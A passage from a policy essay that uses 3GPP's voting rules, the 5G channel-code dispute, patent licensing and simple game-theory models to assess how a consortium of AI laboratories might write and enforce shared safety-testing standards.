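The same rule has different effects in a very small body, where each vote is a large share of the total.

| Votes cast | Votes needed to pass | Share of votes cast | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% | 3 |
| 21 | 15 | 71.4% | 7 |

If six laboratories vote and four are in favour, the proposal gets 66.7% and fails, so any two can block it. With seven laboratories, blocking would take three, as it does among 3GPP's seven Organizational Partners. Abstentions can make blocking easier again. If four of the seven abstain, any one of the remaining three can block the proposal.

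The 30% quorum would be too low. In a group of six laboratories, it comes to two votes, so two could adopt a text while the other four abstained.

Affiliated companies would cause more trouble, because many firms hold several 3GPP memberships. Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong (2024), in *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process*, counted about 550 companies behind 848 memberships in autumn 2023. 3GPP therefore caps each corporate group at eight votes through any one Organizational Partner and sixteen in all. Sixteen votes would be about 5% of a 300-vote ballot.

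In a body of six laboratories, these caps would be useless. A laboratory that registered two subsidiaries would have three of the eight votes and could block any proposal, because the other five laboratories would have only 62.5%. With thirteen votes, spread across two partners, it would have 72.2% and could pass any proposal. The cap would still allow it three more votes. Its rivals would have to register subsidiaries of their own, and if all six laboratories reached sixteen votes, they would again have equal shares and any two could block a proposal.

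A small consortium should give each corporate group one vote, but it would have to define a group. 3GPP counts companies as one group if they share consolidated financial statements. Under that rule, Google and Anthropic would have separate votes even though Google has invested in Anthropic.

Admitting outsiders would dilute the laboratories' power more slowly than one might expect. If fourteen outsiders, such as universities, safety institutes and customers, all voted for a proposal and the six laboratories all voted against it, the proposal would get 70% of the vote and fail. It would pass if a fifteenth outsider joined and voted for it, but the laboratories would have little reason to follow a specification they had all opposed.

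### Polar codes against LDPC

In 2016, 3GPP's members had to choose a channel code for 5G. A channel code adds extra bits to a transmission so that a phone can find and repair errors caused by radio noise. 3G and 4G had relied heavily on turbo codes. Most companies now preferred low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s. Huawei championed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Polar codes provably approach the highest error-free data rate a noisy channel allows, but nobody had yet used them in a commercial product. Patents gave companies a further stake in the outcome, since the basic LDPC patents had expired while those on polar codes were still in force, as ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* notes.

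The camps crossed national lines when the radio working group met in Gothenburg in August. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel supported LDPC, and so did the Chinese firms ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom sided with Huawei. Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to keep turbo codes and use LDPC only for the highest speeds. LDPC's supporters, about two dozen companies, made up less than 71% of those that had taken a side.

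The chair postponed the choice of a channel code for user data until the next meeting. According to the chair's notes, quoted in AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the group also had to agree on "the observations that led to the decision". Members would therefore settle the facts before they argued about which code to choose.

This helped less than one might hope. Companies agreed that polar codes could be implemented, although no commercial implementations existed and some companies had concerns. Eight organisations, including AccelerComm, Ericsson, LG and Orange, concluded from this that polar codes carried a "significant risk" in *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), their proposal to the October meeting in Lisbon. They also raised concerns about flexible LDPC codes, which helped those who wanted turbo codes. Companies that accept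 the same facts can still disagree about how much risk those facts imply, and AI laboratories would have the same difficulty interpreting a test score.

The Lisbon meeting had more than 2,000 document numbers for one week. At about three in the morning, the group chose LDPC codes for large blocks of user data. By then, according to TechNode (2018), only Huawei still supported using polar codes alone, and most Chinese manufacturers wanted a mixture of LDPC and polar codes.

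The companies settled the rest in Reno in November. WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020) describes another agreement reached in the early hours of the morning. User data would use LDPC, and the control channel, which manages how that data moves, would use polar codes. Signals Research Group, an analyst firm that attended, calls the result "an agreement of sorts" in *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016). But the agreement has lasted. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) gives LDPC and polar codes as the baseline for the 6G study, and in June 2026 the radio plenary agreed to support an additional LDPC design under certain conditions.

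In May 2018, Chinese internet users discovered that Lenovo had backed LDPC in the early rounds and accused it of disloyalty to Huawei, although Lenovo had supported polar codes in the final round. China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that Lenovo's vice president Huang Ying said such debates were mainly technical and that many other Chinese firms had made the same choice. The company's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, had to come out of retirement to defend it. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* quotes his letter to employees, which described a "war" against the company's honour.

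Public records make it harder for a company to block a proposal quietly, but they also expose delegates to this kind of pressure. A Chinese laboratory that supported an American proposal for testing models could expect worse pressure, as could an American laboratory that supported a Chinese one. An AI consortium might publish the contributions and the final result but keep members' positions in contested rounds confidential. 3GPP allows secret ballots on technical questions, but only in exceptional cases.

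The companies could settle because both codes worked and there were two channels to divide between them. As a result, every 5G phone needs decoders for both. Disputes about measurement often allow a similar compromise. If one laboratory wants ten attempts per network and another wants twenty, the protocol can require both scores, though everyone will need more computing time. A dispute about whether a model is safe to release is harder to settle this way, although the parties might agree on a limited release to vetted customers. The companies were also under pressure to meet the 5G timetable, whereas a laboratory that dislikes a proposed safety test may be content to let the argument continue.

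### Who writes and who leads

A few companies do most of the drafting. In a commercial database of nearly a million contributions submitted from 2016 to October 2023, Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong found that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE, about 1% of the member companies, wrote 54%. No other company wrote more than 3%, and over 300 members wrote none. Satellite companies are well represented among the members but wrote only 1%.

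All three authors work for Qualcomm, which earns royalties on technology it contributes and so benefits from the view that most participants depend on the work of a few inventors. The figures also measure effort better than influence. Casaccia and colleagues point out that a corrected comma and a proposal backed by months of simulations each count as one contribution, and the count includes proposals that the groups rejected. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

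An AI consortium in which six laboratories wrote most of the text would therefore resemble 3GPP at its core, but it would lack the hundreds of other members around it. Network operators are among the largest groups in 3GPP, and they buy the equipment, so a manufacturer has to persuade its future customers as well as its competitors. In the channel-coding dispute, large operators such as Verizon and Vodafone took different sides. Banks, hospitals and government departments that buy AI systems could play the operators' role, but few of them employ people who can judge a test for dangerous abilities. The safety institutes do, which is a strong reason to make them full members of the working groups.

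Companies can also gain influence by supplying the chair. Chairs judge whether an objection prevents consensus, declare working agreements and choose the order of questions in a vote. They must act impartially, and a member who thinks a chair has been biased can have that objection recorded and appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group. Winning the post is easier than passing a disputed text, because if no candidate gets 71% in the first ballot, whoever gets more votes in a later round between two candidates wins.

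In a group of six laboratories, a chair employed by one of them would regularly have to decide whether objections from that company or its closest rival were important enough to stop the text. The consortium could avoid this by electing chairs from safety institutes or universities, which 3GPP's rules would allow as long as the institution was a member.

### The speed objection

3GPP looks much too slow for AI. The specification phase for the 6G radio takes 21 months, from March 2027 to December 2028, and networks should open to customers around 2030. In the 21 months from March 2024, Anthropic went from Claude 3 to Claude 4.5, via 3.5, 3.7 and 4. Methods also changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before answering. A test protocol written a year earlier with a tight limit on answer length would have underestimated its abilities.

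Much of the delay, however, occurs because the parts of a mobile network have to fit together, so the groups have to wait for one another. Ngo and colleagues report that the core-network group expects to finish its 6G studies around September 2027, six months after the architecture group and three months after the security group, because its protocols depend on their decisions. The schedule also follows the ITU's calendar, which calls for proposals in early 2029. Tests for dangerous AI abilities depend on one another much less, so one working group could publish a protocol for testing whether a model can break into computer systems while another was still debating biology tests.

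Revising a specification is also much faster than writing one. The plenaries meet every quarter, so a change request that a working group agrees in February can be approved in March. Contested questions can also be settled quickly. On 23 August 2024, the chair of the architecture group declared a working agreement about energy saving in 5G. A member challenged it, and the plenary confirmed it by vote 20 days later, on 12 September. Even the much harder dispute over channel coding took only about seven months, from spring to November 2016.

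An AI consortium could therefore separate the parts of a protocol by how quickly they go out of date. The rules for reporting results and the definitions of "breach" and "attempt" could stay fixed for a year or two. The tools, time limits and tasks could go into annexes that the working group revises every quarter. 3GPP itself seems to see room for improvement, since the June 2026 plenary agenda in *Cheat sheet* includes a study on modernising the format of its specifications and its procedures.

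Frequent revision is a bigger problem for tests than for phones because it makes results harder to compare. If the group raises the time limit from four hours to eight, a new model may score higher than its predecessor only because it had more time. Testers would have to run at least one older model under both versions to see how much of the difference came from the rule change. They would also have to report which version they used for each result. The consortium would need a rule about which version applies on the day of a release, or developers would pick the most convenient one. Quarterly changes would also mean more meetings, which large laboratories can staff more easily than small members.

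When a model shows a dangerous ability that no protocol covers, the group would have to start with a new work item and probably a study, because small revisions would not help much. A working agreement could shorten the wait, since members can use the text as soon as the chair declares the agreement. They would need a clear majority that was likely to hold, because losing a vote at the next meeting would overturn the agreement after some laboratories had already tested their models with the text.

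## Patent policy and the reward for contributing

Companies need a reason to write the text that 3GPP members vote on. 3GPP doesn't pay for contributions, but a company can recover its costs, and sometimes far more, if the specification includes a technique on which the company holds a patent.

### The duty to declare and license

3GPP has no patent policy of its own. Under Article 55 of its working procedures, each Organizational Partner's policy binds the companies that joined through it. Members should declare, as early as they can, any patent they believe is or might become essential, and the partners should encourage them to license such patents on FRAND terms. ETSI's policy matters most in practice because companies send ETSI their declarations for mobile standards.

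ETSI (2026) defines a patent as essential if "it is not possible on technical (but not commercial) grounds" to comply with the standard without infringing it. If every 5G phone has to perform a certain calculation to read the control channel, for example, a patent on that calculation is essential. A patent on a cheaper antenna is not essential if a more expensive antenna also meets the specification.

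A member that proposes a technical solution must tell ETSI in good faith about any of its own patents that the proposal would make essential, but it does not have to search its files for them. The Director-General then asks the owner for an irrevocable written undertaking, within three months, that it is prepared to license everyone who makes, sells or uses conforming equipment (ETSI, 2022). The owner may require licensees to offer their own patents in return, and the undertaking binds anyone who later buys the patent. Under the policy, owners should be "adequately and fairly rewarded", but no price is set and ETSI leaves licence terms to the companies.

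If a patent owner refuses to grant a licence before a standard is published, ETSI's General Assembly looks for a workable alternative that avoids the patent. If it finds none, work on the standard stops, and a member that still refuses must explain its reasons in writing. After publication, the Assembly can vote to send the standard back to its committee to be rewritten without the patented technology. As a last resort, it asks the European Commission what to do, and the Commission could withdraw recognition of the standard. ETSI never forces the owner to grant a licence. The threat of a redesign is credible while the standard is a draft, but much less so once factories are making phones that follow it.

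These rules let engineers mostly ignore patents. A 2004 3GPP document describes a committee's main task as finding the best technical solution, and treats a patent as a problem only if FRAND licences are unavailable.

### What an essential patent earns

When companies cannot agree on a royalty, a court may have to set one. The European Patent Office (EPO) surveyed 65 court documents from seven jurisdictions in *Methodologies for FRAND determination* (2026). Courts had set a rate themselves in 20 cases by March 2026. Most started from comparable licences, meaning what similar companies had paid for similar patents. A smaller group worked from the top down, which takes one multiplication:

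royalty per phone = price of the phone × total rate for all essential patents × the owner's share of those patents

Courts have repeatedly put the total royalty rate for 4G between 6% and 10%. At 8%, the owners of all the essential patents would together receive $24 from a $300 phone. A company with 200 of 2,000 essential patents would get a tenth of that, or $2.40. If manufacturers sold 100 million such phones a year, the company would collect $240 million. One more essential patent would raise its share from 10% to 201/2,001, or 10.04%, adding about $1.1 million a year, enough to pay for several engineers to attend meetings.

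Actual receipts are often lower, because companies that both own patents and make phones license each other and pay only the difference. But IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race in $15 Billion 5G* values 5G licensing at $15 billion a year, so each percentage point of that total is worth $150 million.

Much of the work of drafting, such as correcting errors in a specification, produces no patents and therefore earns no royalties. According to the EPO, courts have generally preferred to count patents rather than contributions because patents correspond to legal rights. Casaccia and colleagues report that two of the radio working groups account for 93% of declared 5G patents, yet several other groups also receive large numbers of contributions. Companies evidently do a lot of drafting without expecting royalties from it. They may do so because they sell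 equipment that has to work with everyone else's, a motive that AI laboratories mostly lack.

### Over-declaration

The royalty formula also rewards companies for declaring patents that are not essential. If negotiators counted declarations without checking them, the company in the example could declare another 200 patents and raise its share to 400 of 2,200. Its income would grow from $240 million to $436 million, at the other owners' expense. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei*, an English court warned that counting patents "creates a perverse incentive to declare as many patents as possible" (quoted in Charles River Associates' *A critical review of 5G SEP studies*).

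PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) reports that the number of patent families declared for 5G rose from 18,545 in 2019 to 137,446 by April 2025. (A family is a set of patents and applications for the same invention in different countries.) Fewer than half of these families (62,276) included a granted patent in at least one of six major jurisdictions. When the firm's engineers compared patents with specifications, they found that the share that was actually essential had never reached 50% for any generation of mobile technology.

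The British patent office's estimate is lower still, with 25–40% of declared patents being essential. Mallinson (2025), in *Keith Mallinson submission to UK IPO SEP Consultation*, reasonably replies that this is to be expected. ETSI asks for patents that might become essential, while both the specification and the patent application can still change. Some courts have also refused to enforce patents that owners declared late, and LexisNexis' *Patent declaration statistics* reports that companies responded by declaring as early as possible. A low essential share is therefore weak evidence that companies declare patents in bad faith.

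The uncertainty still takes a lot of work to resolve, because no standards body checks whether a declared patent is essential, as JD Supra's *The Shifting SEP Litigation Landscape* notes. *A Framework for Graph-Conditioned Hierarchical Shapley Attribution in Patent Valuation* (2026) reports that the parties in the American case *TCL v. Ericsson* spent over 50 hours on each contested patent family. Examining all 62,276 families with a granted patent that thoroughly would take about 3.1 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,700 people. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to make licensing more transparent, but it dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. PA Consulting mentions attempts to revive the idea.

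### Patents timed for meetings, and lawsuits

Some companies seem to time their patent filings around standards meetings. In *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) studied the first 77 meetings on the main 3G and 4G radio technologies, held over more than 12 years. They matched over 14,000 patents to the 939 people who attended and to inventors who did not. Companies filed far more of the patents they later declared essential just before or during meetings than at other times, and the patents filed around meetings had considerably less technical merit. The pattern was strongest among firms that owned patents and made products, and among the leaders of the previous generation.

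Even an honest company would file just before a meeting, because in most countries an inventor must file before making an idea public, and submitting a contribution makes it public. The low merit of these patents is harder to excuse. The journal version, Kang (2015), describes companies that sent the inventors to the meeting to negotiate the patented technique into the standard, and warns that such patents can raise prices and make standards needlessly complicated.

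Essential patents also end up in court more often than comparable patents. A presentation by Bekkers cites a 2012 study he co-wrote, which put the chance of a lawsuit over 20 years at 15.9% for patents declared essential and 2.9% for the others. Part of this gap probably reflects the patents' value, since people rarely sue over worthless patents. Courts have not settled what "fair and reasonable" means. The EPO found that the same total royalty rates for 3G and 4G recur largely because courts cite one another, and that the parties in a single case might propose as many as 54 licences for comparison.

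### A better way to test a model

Suppose a laboratory finds a better method of elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full capabilities. In the break-in test, a model gets into 12 of the 50 networks with the usual method. With the new method, the same model keeps notes on its failures, hands parts of the job to copies of itself, and gets into 30. Anyone using the usual method would seriously underestimate the danger, so the specification should include the new one.

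A patent would earn the laboratory very little. Patent offices often take years to grant one, by which time the method may be obsolete. Rivals test their models in private, so the owner would struggle to find out who was using the method. It would also have very few customers. If five rival laboratories each tested ten models a year and paid $10,000 per test, the owner would receive $500,000 a year, compared with $240 million in the phone example. At $1 million per test it would receive $50 million, but only if the others kept testing. Unlike a phone royalty, which is charged on sales, this royalty would be charged on checking whether a model is dangerous.

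Most of the method's value lies in the exact instructions, the tool settings and the records of what failed. ETSI's definition of intellectual property excludes trade secrets, so a FRAND promise would not cover this know-how. The laboratory could license a patent on reasonable terms and still withhold what a rival needs to make the method work.

An AI laboratory that also contributed its know-how would lose control of it. ETSI treats committee documents as public unless the chair has accepted them as confidential, and that protection ends when the information appears in a published standard. Rivals could then use the method to improve their own models. A patent lets a 3GPP member publish its invention and still get paid, but the AI laboratory would have to choose between publishing its method and profiting from it.

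### Royalty-free standards

Some standards bodies ask patent owners to charge nothing. *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras, 2017) traces this preference through two internet standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A company that joins a W3C working group promises to license its essential patents free of charge to anyone who implements the standard. It can exclude a particular patent if it announces the exclusion by a deadline, so that the group has time to design around the patent.

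The CA/Browser Forum also uses royalty-free licensing, and kept it when it revised its patent policy in 2026. In the forum, browser makers and issuers of website security certificates agree on rules for those certificates. Members who did not accept the new patent agreement faced suspension from June and automatic loss of membership in September. Because the forum's rules concern security, it is a closer parallel to an AI consortium than 3GPP is.

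Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang tested whether royalties are the main reason to take part in standards bodies by looking for a drop in participation after two policy changes. The W3C switched from FRAND to royalty-free licensing in 2003, and in 2015 IEEE, which standardises Wi-Fi, made it harder for patent owners to obtain court orders against products and encouraged lower royalties. They found little or no measurable decline, according to Unified Patents' *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect*. ACT's *Does Patent Monetization Promote SSO Participation* (2021) quotes a passage describing the link between patent policy, innovation and participation as "much weaker than purely theoretical arguments to the contrary often suggest". Unified Patents, which challenges patents, supported Simcoe and Zhang's research, and ACT is a trade group that lobbies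 on patent licensing.

Critics of the IEEE policy looked at different outcomes. JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?* blames the policy for delays to Wi-Fi standards and for an unprecedented rise in the number of patent owners who refused to promise reasonable terms. Both accounts could be right, since a company can keep sending engineers while it withholds its patents.

*Standard-setting and the incentives to innovate* (2026) compares innovation at firms that the IEEE change affected to different degrees. Owners of essential patents innovated less after the change. Other firms patented more, especially those whose technology was furthest from the standards, and the total rose. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, as the low-merit filings in 3GPP show, but the result suggests that weaker royalties change who contributes as well as how much.

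Frontier developers sell products and earn little from licensing patents, so they resemble the companies that joined the W3C more than they resemble Qualcomm. Royalty-free terms would cost them almost nothing. Such terms would also let a university or safety institute run a test without negotiating a licence, and a consortium would have no reason to count anyone's patents. The terms would need to cover software too. ETSI already requires members who contribute software to let others use it free of charge for checking conformity, but that copyright licence includes no patent rights, so an AI consortium would have to add them. Members' promises would still not bind an outsider who held a relevant patent, but FRAND policies have the same weakness.

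### Influence, savings and reputation

A laboratory that writes the protocol can make it suit its own software and staff, and this influence may be the strongest incentive to contribute. It is also the most dangerous one, because a laboratory that writes the break-in test could choose kinds of network that its own models handle badly, making them appear safer than their rivals.

Saving money on testing is a healthier motive for contributing. Suppose four customers or regulators each demand a different version of a test that costs $200,000 to run. A laboratory that releases five models a year would spend $4 million a year on these tests, but only $1 million with one common protocol. Even if it wrote the protocol alone, with a drafting team that cost $2.5 million a year, it would save money overall. It would gain more if a rival wrote the protocol, because both would save $3 million but only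 the rival would pay for the team. Because there are only six laboratories, they could probably agree to share the work. The savings depend on someone demanding the tests.

Reputation rewards individuals as much as companies. Researchers like to see their names on a method that others use, and a laboratory that publishes good tests may find it easier to recruit. But a company gets much of this credit from a well-written paper, without spending a year in meetings, and it can choose which parts of the method to publish.

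Weak patent stakes would therefore make agreement easier but some contributions scarcer. Laboratories, unlike the owners of rival channel codes, would have no royalties to fight over and no reason to add unnecessary patented steps to a protocol. They would still argue about tests that make their own models look dangerous. The six would probably supply definitions, scoring rules and comments on drafts willingly, since these reveal little. They would hold back their best elicitation methods, which determine whether a test finds the danger.

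Public money could fill part of that gap. Safety institutes pay people to develop tests and have no products to protect, and Britain's institute already gives away its *Inspect* software. But their budgets are tiny beside $15 billion a year in patent royalties, and their staff may not know the techniques that a model's own developers have learned. The protocol could instead set a public method as the minimum and require each laboratory to report a second score from its own best method. The laboratory could keep that method secret, but the requirement would depend on it to disclose evidence that its model was more dangerous than the public test suggested.

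## Why firms follow compatibility standards and may not follow safety standards

An AI lab that helps write a specification still has to decide whether to follow it. 3GPP's members promise to use its results only "to the extent feasible", and 3GPP cannot punish a company that ignores them. It hardly needs to, because a phone that departs from the specifications usually cannot connect to the network.

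Most of 3GPP's specifications are compatibility standards, which let products work together, so each firm gains when others use them. A safety standard limits harm to other people, and a firm may gain by ignoring it. An AI consortium would mostly write safety standards, so it could not assume that its members would comply as 3GPP's members do. Two simple games from economics show why.

### Choosing between two standards

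Two phone makers must each choose standard A or standard B, and their products work together only if the choices match. Firm 1 owns patents on A, and Firm 2 owns patents on B. In each cell below, the first number is Firm 1's profit and the second is Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each firm would like its own standard to win. But once both use A, Firm 2's profit would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched to B, so it stays. If both used B, Firm 1 would stay for the same reason. Economists call this a coordination game. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses a game of this form to describe how firms choose compatibility standards. A firm may prefer one standard because it owns patents on it, has a head start in designing products for it, or has many customers who already use it. A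 firm will push harder for its preferred standard if it stands to gain more from it.

The main danger is that the firms fail to agree. If they choose without talking, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its favourite standard 60% of the time. They then mismatch 52% of the time and each earn 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's standard. Committees help prevent this. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares negotiation in a committee with a market in which one firm commits to a standard and hopes the other follows. In its model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement.

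Once firms agree on a compatibility standard, nobody has to police it. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing, meaning that a firm's own departure must hurt it immediately, without retaliation from others. For example, a phone maker that abandons the standard is left with phones that cannot register with a network. Stephen Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that states have mostly disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to adopt, and that their relative power explains the outcome. The dispute over 5G channel codes was similar, since every company wanted a common code but they disagreed about whose to use.

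Parties keep to an agreement without outside enforcement only while their incentives stay the same. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes how delegates from twenty nations agreed on common telegraph standards in 1865, before incompatible systems had taken hold. The system worked for decades, but in the First World War Britain cut Germany's undersea cables because isolating an enemy had become more useful than staying connected to it.

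### Skipping the safety work

If two AI laboratories agree to spend three months testing and securing each new model before release, either one can reach customers first by skipping this work.

| | Laboratory 2 complies | Laboratory 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Laboratory 1 skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Laboratory 2 complies with the safety standard, Laboratory 1 gets a payoff of 3 by complying and 4 by skipping it. If Laboratory 2 skips it, Laboratory 1 gets 1 by complying and 2 by skipping. Laboratory 1 does better by skipping in either case, and Laboratory 2 faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both complied.

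Even an excellent agreement can fail here. Stein calls solving this kind of problem collaboration, and he argues that it requires ways to detect cheating and ensure compliance. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, apply the same distinction to standards. Harm that spills over onto others, such as pollution, creates a prisoner's dilemma, while products that gain value as more people use them create a coordination game. They find that the two typically lead to different mixtures of private and public governance.

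A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose that any laboratory that skips the work loses 1.5:

| | Laboratory 2 complies | Laboratory 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 complies | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Laboratory 1 skips | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1.5 for skipping, a laboratory gets 3 by complying and 2.5 by skipping if the other laboratory complies, and 1 and 0.5 if it does not. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if someone always caught the offender, because skipping without a penalty gains exactly 1 in both cases. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the expected penalty is 0.75 and skipping is again the better choice. A penalty of 1.5 works only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

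### Whether AI developers face this dilemma

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies could face this problem. One company might cut its spending on safety to move faster, and its rivals might then cut theirs because they expect to fall behind. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't usually compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make safety failures expensive for drug companies.

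They also give a formula for when a company should cooperate, which depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival's cooperation. With the payoffs above, complying is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Skipping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Skipping is always worth 1 more, even if the company is certain that its rival will comply. Meetings and declarations that only build trust would therefore not change the company's choice.

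These payoffs are assumptions, however, and a small change in them would make a laboratory's best choice depend on whether it expects its rival to comply. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a laboratory that skips the safety work while its rival complies gets 2.5 instead of 4, it does better to comply whenever it thinks the chance of its rival complying is above two-thirds. A consortium could then succeed without penalties by letting each laboratory see that the others had done the work.

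Laboratories release new models every few months, and this repetition also encourages compliance. If one breach ends the agreement for good, the offender gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in every later round, because both laboratories get 2 instead of 3. Complying is therefore worthwhile if a laboratory values each round at least half as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this reasoning, because a single lead might decide the whole contest. Retaliation is also an odd punishment here, because the other laboratory would skip its own safety work and the public would bear part of the harm.

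Real negotiations rarely fit only one of the two games. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states usually have to bargain over the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. He also finds that a longer future makes cheating less attractive but gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last. AI laboratories would argue much harder over a threshold fixed for ten years than over one they could revise every quarter. Quarterly revisions would therefore make bargaining easier, and each laboratory would still have a reason not to cheat as long as they all expected to keep meeting.

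Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a useful worst case rather than a realistic description. Employees and founders may dislike releasing a dangerous model so much that they would rather comply with a safety standard than skip it, and this dislike has the same effect as a fine. Askell and colleagues also warn that always describing companies as driven by profit may help make them so.

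### Measurement

A common testing method comes closest to a coordination game. In the earlier example, a laboratory's four customers each demanded a different version of a test. The laboratory would save $3 million a year if all four accepted the same version, so nobody would have to force it to use that version.

But laboratories need a common test less than phone makers need a common radio signal, because an AI model works equally well whichever test its developer uses. Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue similarly in *Taking Standards Seriously* that AI systems depend much less on global uniformity than networks do. Suppose that two laboratories disagree about methods A and B, with the same payoffs as the phone makers, except that each can earn 2.5 by publishing results from its preferred method. The laboratory that gets only 2 from its rival's method will now leave the agreement. A shared method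 therefore needs customers who insist on it. If they refuse to accept non-standard results, the 2.5 falls to 0 and the agreement holds again.

One obvious objection is that laboratories will compete over which test method favours their models. In the break-in test, one laboratory might propose ten attempts of four hours each, and another a single attempt of 40 hours. The total time is the same, but a model that improves slowly over a long attempt will do better in the second version. Its developer would want a high score if it sells the model to security teams, but a low one if it faces a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about whether perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a suitable metric for limiting AI. Farrell and Simcoe note that when performance is hard to measure, people become more sceptical of what interested firms claim about it.

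This objection is correct, but the problem it describes is more about bargaining than cheating. The laboratories could use both methods, as the phone makers did to settle the channel-code dispute, and an outsider could easily see whether they had reported both scores.

A laboratory that runs the agreed test on its own model can cheat. It can follow every written instruction but put little effort into drawing out the model's capabilities, which saves money and makes the model look safer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies, of which only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Faveri and colleagues conclude from the history of telecommunications that trust should rest on verification rather than goodwill. An AI consortium would most need to verify how much effort a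 laboratory put into drawing out its model's capabilities.

Comparable scores would also put pressure on laboratories to publish them. If the laboratory with the safest model publishes its score, buyers will suspect that the others are hiding poor ones. The second safest then has a reason to publish, followed by the third. This could lead most laboratories to publish without a rule requiring it, but only if buyers know that the test exists and care about the result.

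### Thresholds and required responses

If a threshold requires no response, a laboratory whose model reaches it suffers little beyond some bad publicity. If it does require one, laboratories face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a model that breaches at least 20 of 50 networks must wait three months for stronger safeguards. A laboratory whose model breaches 22 loses three months of sales to a rival whose model breaches 18. The first laboratory would gain from a threshold of 25, a less thorough test, or a lenient interpretation of "stronger safeguards".

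Companies have nevertheless adopted thresholds and responses voluntarily, in safety policies they began publishing in 2023, before any law required it. METR counts nine policies with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. A simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict this. Concern about harm, concern for reputation and the prospect of regulation evidently affect companies' incentives.

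The policies also give the companies that wrote them a lot of discretion. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's compared the help that novices get from a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's referred to a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft used qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' policies with international risk management standards and found that the policies often fail to explain why a threshold was set at a given level or how a test result relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. Outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise, and all 12 policies that METR compares allow for later changes.

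OpenAI openly stated the competitive problem in its April 2025 policy, in which it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its 2018 commitment, which Askell and colleagues quote, was more generous. OpenAI said then that if a safety-conscious project was close to building artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

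Conditional promises like the 2025 clause can sustain cooperation in repeated games, even though the clause looks like an excuse to cut safety work. Its weakness is that each company decides for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. Even if the consortium never fined anyone, a shared threshold and a precisely worded response would help by letting everyone see who had complied, so that one company could not relax its safeguards because of a rumour about another.

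A manufacturer could gain by ignoring 3GPP's limits on stray emissions from phones, which are the closest thing 3GPP has to a safety standard. 3GPP relies on outside regulators to deter this by keeping phones that break their radio rules off the market.

### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania, argue that voluntary standards are the best practical way to govern AI. They say that critics should compare these standards with governments as they are, and that governments are slow and short of experts. European officials spent over a year drafting an AI law that assumed each system would serve a single purpose, and had to revise it after ChatGPT appeared. The law also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Mueller and Yoo argue that such thresholds quickly become outdated, and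 cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power.

Private standards, by contrast, can compete. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete. Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

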